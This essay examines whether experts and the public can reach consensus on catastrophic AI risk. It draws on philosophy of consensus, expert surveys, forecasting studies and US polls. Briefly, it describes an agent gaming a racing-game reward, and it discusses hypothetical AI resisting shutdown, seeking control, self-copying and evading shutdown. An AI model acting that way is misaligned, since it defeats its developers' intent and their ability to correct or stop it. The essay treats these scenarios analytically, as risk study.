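# Whether Experts and the Public Can Agree on AI Risk, and What Past Hazardous Technologies Show

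## What consensus means, and what a divided society can agree on

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Experts disagree about how large that chance is, and governments have to choose a policy while the disagreement lasts. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for limits on the pace of their own industry's work. Other experts think the danger is remote. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, states their view clearly. It advises policymakers to spend most of their time and energy on more urgent harms, and to take up the threat to human survival as AI comes closer to human-level ability. Part of that advice rested on the weakness of the AI agents of mid-2025. Agents have improved a great deal since,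 but that does not answer the argument that more urgent harms should take priority.

A minister facing these opposing camps would find it hard to wait for a consensus without knowing who has to agree, and on what.

Each study sets its own threshold for how many deaths count as a catastrophe, so two estimates of "catastrophic risk" may measure different things. The term "existential risk" is narrower and means the chance of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

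Discussion of how AI might cause a catastrophe centres on misuse and loss of control. In misuse, AI makes people more capable of doing harm, for example by helping a small group design a pathogen or attack a power grid. In loss of control, an AI system pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. This can start with a badly specified task. In an example from Brookings, developers rewarded an AI agent for collecting points in a racing game, and it learned to circle and collect points without ever finishing the race. Such behaviour is a nuisance in a weak system, but a far more capable one might work out that it cannot finish its task if people switch it off, and that control over its surroundings would help with almost any task. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, regards survival as the most dangerous subgoal such a system could form.

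### Four questions and three groups

A consensus on AI risk could mean agreement that a hazard exists, or agreement on how likely it is, what to do about it, or who should decide. People can agree on one of these and disagree on the others. In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, proposes no policy and does not name who should decide. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and wanted more research could sign it, and so could someone who thought extinction likely and wanted a ban.

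People can also want the same measure but disagree about the odds, as two neighbours may both fit smoke alarms with quite different ideas of how often houses burn. And agreeing on a measure, such as outside testing of new AI models, does not settle whether the company, a national regulator or an international body has the authority to stop a release when the results are bad.

Consensus can form among experts, the public, or an industry. Expert consensus is general agreement among those with relevant knowledge, based on evidence rather than a vote or pressure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines scientific consensus similarly but also requires that rigorous evidence accumulate over time. Public consensus is a view held by a large, stable majority of ordinary people across political camps. Industry consensus is the public position shared by the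 firms that make or sell a technology, and it may differ from what their own scientists believe.

A consensus within one group of experts may not extend to another. In mid-2025 Brookings described a consensus within the AI industry that building ever larger versions of existing systems would produce human-level general intelligence by 2030. Yet about three-quarters of the researchers who answered an earlier survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, thought that method was unlikely to succeed.

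### When expert agreement is evidence

Most policymakers cannot check the science themselves, so they have to decide how much weight to give scientists' agreement. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that an outsider may infer that a claim is true from expert agreement when shared knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. This requires ruling out other explanations. The experts may have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time off a broken watch. A common bias or misleading evidence may have led them all to the same error. Or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to truth.

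Miller's example of the last comes from John Beatty's work. In 1956 leading geneticists drafted a report for the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation, and hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on radiation safety, and they believed the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty.

In Miller's sense, a consensus can exist even when some people disagree. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but Miller still counts the view that it does as a consensus, because researchers, doctors and teachers all work from it. It matters how people came to agree, because a guru's opinion is no more credible when all the guru's followers repeat it.

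One might hope that size and variety would take care of this. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argued that agreement points to knowledge when the group is large, nobody has coerced it, and no shared interest or bias runs through it. (Soviet biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theories risked the Gulag, so their agreement with Lysenko was worthless as evidence.) Tucker's argument is about probabilities. Suppose a scientific community consists of *n* subgroups, each with its own bias, B1 to Bn. Write P(C | B1) for the probability that the first subgroup adopts the consensus view C given its bias, and so on. The chance that bias brings every subgroup to the same view is then

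P(C | B1) × P(C | B2) × … × P(C | Bn).

With many subgroups, this product approaches zero. Knowledge then looks like the better explanation of the consensus, unless the probability of consensus given knowledge, P(C | K), is also tiny.

Miller thinks this is too hasty, for two reasons. The first is that unrelated biases may happen to favor the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, but the cause was a bacterium. An influential 1954 paper seemed to refute the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took continuously than they could from a single course of antibiotics. These influences were independent of one another. In 1984 Barry Marshall tried to overturn the consensus by infecting himself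 with the bacterium and curing himself with antibiotics.

Miller's other reason is that the product measures the chance of unanimity, which is rare even when the evidence is good. If 100 people each have an independent 95 per cent chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is about 0.6 per cent, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97 per cent. Real consensus is wide agreement with a few holdouts, and it is much easier to reach, through knowledge or bias, than Tucker's formula suggests.

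So Miller asks for three conditions together, each of which a community can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The experts must mean the same things by their central terms and accept the same tests of evidence. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, delegates agreed on a document that let each delegation interpret key phrases, such as "reproductive rights", in its own way. Miller does not count this as agreement that could amount to knowledge. Debate about AI has suffered from similar ambiguity. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, two groups of writers with opposed forecasts had to define "strong AGI" because rival uses of the phrase had caused so much confusion. They defined it as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper.

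The evidence must also be varied. If the same pattern appears under several kinds of microscope, it probably comes from the sample rather than the instrument. Similarly, a conclusion deserves more trust when methods with different assumptions all seem to support it and nobody is suppressing contrary results. Miller says "seem" because scientists have no single accepted way of combining different kinds of evidence.

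Finally, the people who agree must be socially diverse. Miller defends this condition with a thought experiment. Suppose researchers agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Epidemiologists find no correlation, and laboratory studies suggest that smoke loses its carcinogenic effect in open air. The evidence is varied and consistent. Then you learn that tobacco companies helped pay for every study. The funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does, even if you cannot find a flaw in any of the studies.

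A shared background can bias a consensus just as shared funding can, even when everyone is honest, because people with the same assumptions tend to miss the same alternatives. Miller cites research by Emily Martin, who argued that biologists long overlooked the egg's active part in fertilisation because they pictured it as a Sleeping Beauty waiting for its prince.

Not everyone accepts the diversity condition. In a later survey of the field, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller reports Jacob Stegenga's view that stricter methods of assessing evidence can make a consensus trustworthy, and that too much diversity hinders this. If Stegenga is right, an outsider may trust a narrow community with rigorous methods, whereas on Miller's view the outsider also has to ask who funded the research and who was missing from the community.

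Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, to organise scientific consensus on AI policy, but concedes that the conference depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, which has a clear interest in what that policy says. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. On Miller's account, though, a finding that AI is safe would be worth less from researchers who all depended on AI companies than from a mixed group. A finding that AI is dangerous would also be worth less if those who agreed on it had all learned to think about the subject in the same small circle.

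### Agreement without shared reasons

Even if experts reached a well-founded consensus on the hazard and its likelihood, people would still have to decide how much risk to accept and for what purpose, and no experiment will resolve their differences on those questions. The American philosopher John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, considered such differences permanent. In his view, citizens under free institutions will continue to hold conflicting religious and moral doctrines, and only oppressive state power could keep them all to a single doctrine.

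Rawls argued that people in a divided society can share a set of political principles that each of them reaches from a different starting point. He called this an overlapping consensus. He imagined three parties to it: a believer whose faith teaches toleration, a follower of the liberal philosophy of Kant or Mill, and someone who accepts the political principles as sufficient in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives a real example. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that every person has a right to religious freedom. The Catholic bishops derived that right from human dignity, as known through revelation and reason. An atheist can reject the appeal to revelation and still defend the same right.

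Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy. They tolerated each other only where neither was strong enough to suppress the other, and toleration would have ended once either became dominant. In an overlapping consensus, each party would keep supporting the shared principle even after winning power.

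Rawls meant the idea for the basic institutions of a democracy, and it does not carry over neatly to regulating a technology. Citizens were to apply their shared principles using common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings, and forecasts of AI catastrophe are very controversial. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this restriction applies weakly, if at all, to less fundamental questions. It therefore would not obviously stop a legislature from acting on a disputed forecast.

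The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) observed in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that judges and citizens who will never agree on a general theory often agree on a result. People can support the same statute protecting endangered species because they believe we have duties to nature, care about the stability of ecosystems, or hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Likewise, people can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. Sunstein called these incompletely theorised agreements and contrasted them with the kind that interested Rawls more, in which people who disagree about particular cases agree on abstract principles.

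Sunstein also described agreements on a general principle that leave the particulars unsettled. Legislators have often managed to create a regulatory agency only by agreeing on a vague requirement, such as that its rules be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety". Much of the dispute then moves to the agency, where officials who took no part in the bargain have to decide what the words require.

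The Asterisk essay shows Sunstein's kind of agreement on AI, though it does not use his term. The *AI 2027* forecasters expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade or so, and their median dates for strong AGI ran from 2030 to 2035. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts slower change, like that brought by electricity or the internet, with people outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. Both groups wanted the law to make developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, disclose their safety measures. They also wanted independent auditors to test those models during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Both opposed giving current AI systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons or other critical systems. But agreement among a handful of writers does not show that a society could agree, and their list includes no limit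 on the pace of AI development, which would cost the companies most.

### The veto objection

If governments act only when experts agree, anyone who can keep the experts from agreeing can keep the government from acting. Miller reports a version of this objection from the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, who argue that the demand for a united scientific front sets a standard too high for science to meet and may silence honest dissenters. Rich opponents of a finding can exploit this standard by calling for more scrutiny however strong the evidence already is, and by creating the impression of an open dispute where there is none. Such a campaign is known as manufactured doubt. It favours the party with the most money, which can block action by prolonging the argument without having to win it.

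Some dissenters, like Marshall, turn out to be right, so ignoring dissenters would be a poor remedy. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner have proposed a test for separating harmful dissent from useful dissent. They consider it harmful when four conditions are all met: wrongly rejecting the disputed hypothesis would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, the research protects producers from risk at the public's expense, and the producers and the public are largely different people. The test is easier to apply in medicine than in AI. Bommasani points out that public health has a recognised system for grading evidence and AI policy has nothing as mature, so it is hard to tell when someone has broken the standard.

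Kirstin Borgerson instead suggests separating the certainty needed for knowledge from the certainty needed for action. If lawmakers are willing to act on evidence that falls short of proof, an interested party gains less by making proof hard to establish.

Defenders of consensus reply that rules imposed without broad consent are easily reversed. Rawls made a similar point about truces, that an arrangement that depends on who holds power may end when power changes hands. American policy on AI shows how quickly a position can be dropped when it belongs to one administration. At the UK summit on AI safety in 2023, as Bommasani recounts, Vice President Kamala Harris committed the United States to addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole. At the Paris summit in 2025, after a change of administration, Vice President J.D. Vance announced, "I'm here to talk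 about AI opportunity." These were speeches, not statutes, and it is unclear whether wider support would have preserved the earlier position.

The objection and the reply conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different groups. The danger of a veto arises when the law waits for experts to be unanimous, and the danger of reversal when the public, or the party out of power, never accepted the law. A government can therefore act before experts agree and still seek broad support for the measure itself. Sunstein's kind of agreement makes that support easier to find, because people can back a measure without accepting each other's forecasts. A well-funded opponent can still fight the measure on its cost without disputing the science.

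## What AI experts agree on, where they differ, and why argument has not settled it

Miller's conditions help an outsider judge a consensus among experts, but experts have not reached one on catastrophic AI risk. It is hard to say how far apart they are, because the amount of disagreement depends on the question. In one large survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In another, about 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Both results can be true because the questions differ: the first was about how likely such outcomes are, and the second was about which risk worried respondents most.

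### Two large surveys

The higher figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, several of them from the Berkeley organisation AI Impacts. In October 2023 they wrote to researchers who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, offering to pay them to answer a survey. 2,778 people took part, 15 per cent of those contacted.

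All respondents received one general question, in which they had to assume that machines would some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100 per cent across five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent put 5 per cent on the worst outcome, and 38 per cent of respondents put at least 10 per cent on it.

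Each person also received one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Of those asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this, 47 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or higher. The share was 41 per cent for the version with a 100-year limit, and 51 per cent for the version that named people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

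The last figure is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability cannot be higher than that of extinction from AI overall. Different people answered each question, so the four-point gap may be due to chance. But wording had a much larger effect elsewhere in the survey. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could take over every occupation. Although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

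The 3 per cent comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey that a team at University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 researchers with AI papers on a preprint server and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of the number invited. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey.

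The team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They read 3,718 written answers and sorted them into about fifty categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse at 9.9 per cent and misinformation at 8.8 per cent. Existential risk was at 3.4 per cent.

That category is narrow. Another 4.0 per cent of answers went under "alignment and control", 2.0 per cent under "advanced AI", 1.6 per cent under unspecified fears about safety, and 1.0 per cent under human disempowerment. Together, all five categories cover at most 12 per cent of answers, or less if some answers fell into more than one, so nearly nine in ten researchers named something else.

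### Why the two results are compatible

Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI might well name fake videos if asked for one worry. Fake videos are already spreading, while extinction, on that estimate, probably will not happen and may seem decades away.

Grace and colleagues found this pattern within their own sample. They listed eleven scenarios and asked respondents how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 per cent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its developers had set its goals badly ranked below several more familiar harms, such as worsening inequality. Yet more than a third of respondents to the same survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

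The UCL team drew a stronger conclusion in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's summary for general readers, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". The data do not support that conclusion. They show that few researchers rank the threat first, but researchers can be concerned about a threat without ranking it first.

Only about 10 per cent of respondents to the AI Impacts survey said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so it would also be wrong to read its figures as the settled judgement of people who have studied the matter. Many of the others may have put the risk at 10 per cent as a round number for "unlikely but possible". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude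 depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their estimates may vary less, but nobody has shown how much less.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides the variety and uncertainty of their opinions. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have both supported work on that subject, so Miller's question about who paid for the research applies here too.

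Grace and colleagues anticipated some of this. They revealed little about the survey's content before people agreed to take part, and they found no large effect when they looked for signs that worried researchers were more likely to respond. They also accept that their respondents are not skilled forecasters, but they argue that an average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that people who know the technology should at least be among those guessing.

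The UCL question has a different weakness, which is that it cannot distinguish a researcher who thinks extinction is impossible from one who gives it a 10 per cent chance but worries more about jobs. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs to know which view a researcher holds. The UCL team concludes that policymakers and researchers should work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks", but a count of people's main worries cannot establish that.

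### Smaller panels and different catastrophes

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others wrote, and can then revise. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Assuming that companies and governments added no new safeguards, the panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Among the most severe risks listed, AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, had the highest figure, 21.5 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even when the experts assumed that pragmatic safeguards were in place.

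Those numbers are higher than the AI Impacts medians and cover a much shorter period, but the threshold for catastrophe is also much lower. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion (which Hurricane Katrina exceeded), or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms. This helps explain why environmental harm and inequality were among the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent.

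The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull upwards. In the AI Impacts survey, for example, the mean for the worst outcome was 9 per cent and the median 5. Saeri and colleagues say that their numbers summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and that a small change in the definitions could move a risk across the 10 per cent line. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or their analysis.

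The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, set a far higher bar for a catastrophe. It surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for the ninth time between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end, or roughly 800 million people.

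The experts gave separate forecasts for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the median expert gave these chances:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
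| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Two experts could agree with every number here and still differ fivefold about the danger this century, because one expects slow progress and the other rapid progress. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen along the way, with some expecting smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

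Estimates by individuals are harder still to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several from that autumn. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's figure could be more or less alarming than Hubinger's, depending on the period Irving had in mind. Comparing Williams's figure with either would require knowing how likely Williams thinks regulation or a slowdown is.

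### What the experts agree on

Experts agree more about what deserves attention than about how likely the risks are. In 2023, 70 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. They also considered the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may follow its instructions to the letter and still produce a result its developers never wanted, as the agent in the racing game did. Of those asked, 54 per cent thought this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

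Experts and superforecasters also broadly agree that AI will probably do serious harm short of a catastrophe. In the LEAP survey, superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, gave a median chance of 70 per cent to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts' median was 62 per cent. Both groups gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

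Few foreign policy specialists expect governments to cope well with AI. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 of these specialists in 2026 and found that they disagreed on almost everything else. But more than 80 per cent expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5 per cent thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with the technology.

Expert opinion on the pace of AI development was split in 2023. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Some 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 39 per cent a faster one. Support for slowing down may have grown since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in November in which more than half of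 AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A shift of that size would matter a great deal to a government looking for expert support, but the difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of it, because wanting to slow the most advanced systems is different from wanting all AI progress to be slower.

### Who counts as an expert

The choice of experts affects the result at least as much as the wording does. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which several groups estimated the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues report median estimates of 0.38 per cent from superforecasters, 2 per cent from specialists in nuclear and biological risk, 3 per cent from AI experts, and 4.75 per cent from people who study existential risk in general, which is more than twelve times the superforecasters' median.

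There is some reason to listen to each of these groups. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, but on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and no one has a record on human extinction. AI researchers understand the technology, but the risk also depends on how armies, markets and governments behave. Those who study existential risk have spent the most time on the question, but people who find the idea implausible seldom enter the field, so it may overrepresent those who were already concerned.

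This last problem also affects the surveys. In the AI Impacts data, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the risk may have made them more worried, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried. Similarly, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5 per cent of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not think it inevitable. They also cite research in sociology suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed, which would be a reason to distrust confident outsiders on both sides.

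Miller's diversity condition favours consulting all of these groups, but it gives no guidance on how to weigh them when they disagree.

### Does knowing the arguments help?

If some experts have never encountered the main arguments, better communication might reduce their disagreement. Severin Field (2025) looked into this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. These experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control.

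The clusters overlapped in their concern, with 78 per cent of all respondents agreeing that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But many did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the worry that an AI would resist being switched off whatever its goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field took this as a reason to explain the concepts better, although a one-time survey cannot show that learning them would change anyone's mind.

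The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to a test in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated, and forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100.

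The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 170. The participants had worked for many hours, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance and misunderstanding do not explain much of the remaining gap. The exercise included only 22 people, all selected because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common each view is.

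Much of their dispute was about the steps between capable AI and catastrophe. The sceptics expected it to take longer before AI far surpassed people in every relevant field. They thought it less common for AI systems to develop goals that could lead to extinction, and they thought that killing every living person would remain difficult even for a very advanced system. They also had more faith in society's response. Small differences of this kind multiply. Suppose one person gives each of four necessary steps a 70 per cent chance, and another gives each 20 per cent. The first arrives at a total of 24 per cent and the second at 0.16 per cent, although they differ by a factor of only 3.5 on any single step. (These figures are invented for illustration, and treat each percentage as the chance of that step once the earlier ones have happened.)

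The groups also started from different views of history. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so a claim that humanity will rapidly end would need extraordinary evidence. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Neither starting point is foolish, and an argument about AI alone can do little to change either. The groups disagreed less when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, and about severe harms other than extinction or collapse.

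The researchers then looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics unpersuaded by the theory said that such a finding would shift their views, and the concerned group would become somewhat less worried if years of progress passed without one. But the researchers expected the answer to even this question to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

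### What a forecasting record can settle

Checking forecasts against events has not yet shown which experts to believe. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the forecasts from its 2022 tournament that had come due. Both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6 per cent. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across all the questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the best short-range forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the rest.

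Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, later found the same bias by comparing forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. It was mostly the leaders of AI companies who had overestimated it, and only slightly.

These results should lower anyone's confidence in forecasts that rely on slow progress, and they make the figures in the rapid column of the LEAP table more relevant. They are less informative about the danger itself. A forecaster who correctly predicts when AI will win a medal can still be wrong about whether a system that capable would escape control, because that depends on goals and institutions as well as skill.

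Some writers expect experts to agree eventually. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying experts in the United States and China on the main risks and how to deal with them. It predicts that their answers would currently be contradictory, with no clear majority, but would converge as the risks become more apparent. The adversarial collaboration partly supports this, since the sceptics wanted demonstrations. But the expected change in views was small, and a demonstration that everyone accepts might come too late to be useful.

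### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take AI seriously but reject much of the case for catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay behind one side of the Asterisk exchange, they argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. This is what they mean by "normal," and they apply the word even to electricity, which changed nearly everything.

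Their argument starts with how slowly technologies spread. A laboratory can improve a method quickly, but businesses then have to build products with it, and workers, firms and laws have to adjust, which in the past took decades. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They conclude that society has time to notice problems and correct them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A clever system can do only what people give it the means to do, so engineers can limit it without making its goals perfect. They can restrict its permissions, monitor what it does, and build in fail-safes, as they do for other dangerous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to the fear that an AI will cause a catastrophe by taking an instruction too literally. They argue that a system that understood instructions so badly would fail at minor tasks long before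 anyone trusted it with important ones.

That last step depends on companies holding back unreliable systems, and many experts doubt that they will. In the Delphi study, competitive dynamics (a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems) tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest severity score. The panel gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The concerned camp also objects that an AI company can immediately use its best model for its own research. If AI can do most of the work of improving AI, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms offers little protection.

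Kapoor and Narayanan addressed part of this in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence, and they point to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. They want governments to reform their institutions and build resilience, which is society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. They consider resilience the most neglected defence.

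The less concerned experts now differ from the concerned camp mainly on whether society will have time to respond, and whether progress on tasks with checkable results will carry over to tasks whose results are harder to check. People can take either side on both questions and still accept that AI is powerful and can do great harm.

### When a measure is worth its cost on both views

People this far apart on the odds can still agree on a measure, and simple arithmetic shows when. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe, *r* the share of that chance which the measure removes, and *c* its cost as a share of everything the catastrophe would destroy. The measure saves *p* × *r* on average and costs *c*, so it pays when

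*p* > *c* / *r*.

A measure that removes a tenth of the risk but sacrifices 0.01 per cent of what is at stake is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1 per cent. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, which put the risk at 20 per cent, would easily support it. The median sceptic, who put it at 0.12 per cent, would also support it.

If the cost rises to 1 per cent and everything else stays the same, the measure is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10 per cent. The concerned group would still support it, and the sceptics would reject it. The median LEAP expert's risk estimate would be exactly at the break-even point if progress is rapid, and far below it if progress is slow.

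The agreement on the cheap measure is fragile. Half of the sceptics put the risk at 0.12 per cent or lower, and anyone below 0.1 per cent would already oppose the measure. If it removed a twentieth of the risk instead of a tenth, the threshold would double to 0.2 per cent and the median sceptic would oppose it too. In practice *r* is a guess, because nobody knows how much outside testing of new models would reduce the risk.

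A critic could also reject the method because it assumes that *p* is reliable enough to multiply. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate them. On their view, a threshold of 0.1 per cent gives false precision to a guess. They would also dispute that *r* is always positive. They argue that rules confining powerful AI to a few companies could make society more fragile by concentrating power and creating single points of failure.

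The arithmetic also assumes that both sides measure losses the same way. Counting all future generations among what is at stake lowers the threshold, because a given sum of money becomes a much smaller share of the total. Someone who thinks faster AI would cure diseases will set the threshold higher, because patients would die waiting during any delay. Using expected value is also open to dispute, because it treats a one in a thousand chance of losing everything as equal to the certain loss of a thousandth. Many people would pay extra to avoid the first, and others refuse to base their decisions on very small chances of enormous losses at all.

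People think in thresholds, even without agreeing on how to set them. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, national-security professionals compared the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe with the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Of these, 61 per cent put the chance at or above their threshold.

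## What the public thinks about AI risk

Most Americans are worried about AI and would accept slower development in return for safety rules. Pollsters found this repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, after several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown and President Donald Trump resisted one for fear of losing ground to China. That majority would count as a public consensus only if it also lasted and included both political camps.

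Most people have no special knowledge of AI, so their agreement is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. But it helps a government judge which measures voters would tolerate and whether a later government would lose support for repealing them.

### The polls of autumn 2026

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a September survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. Of the US adults surveyed, 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

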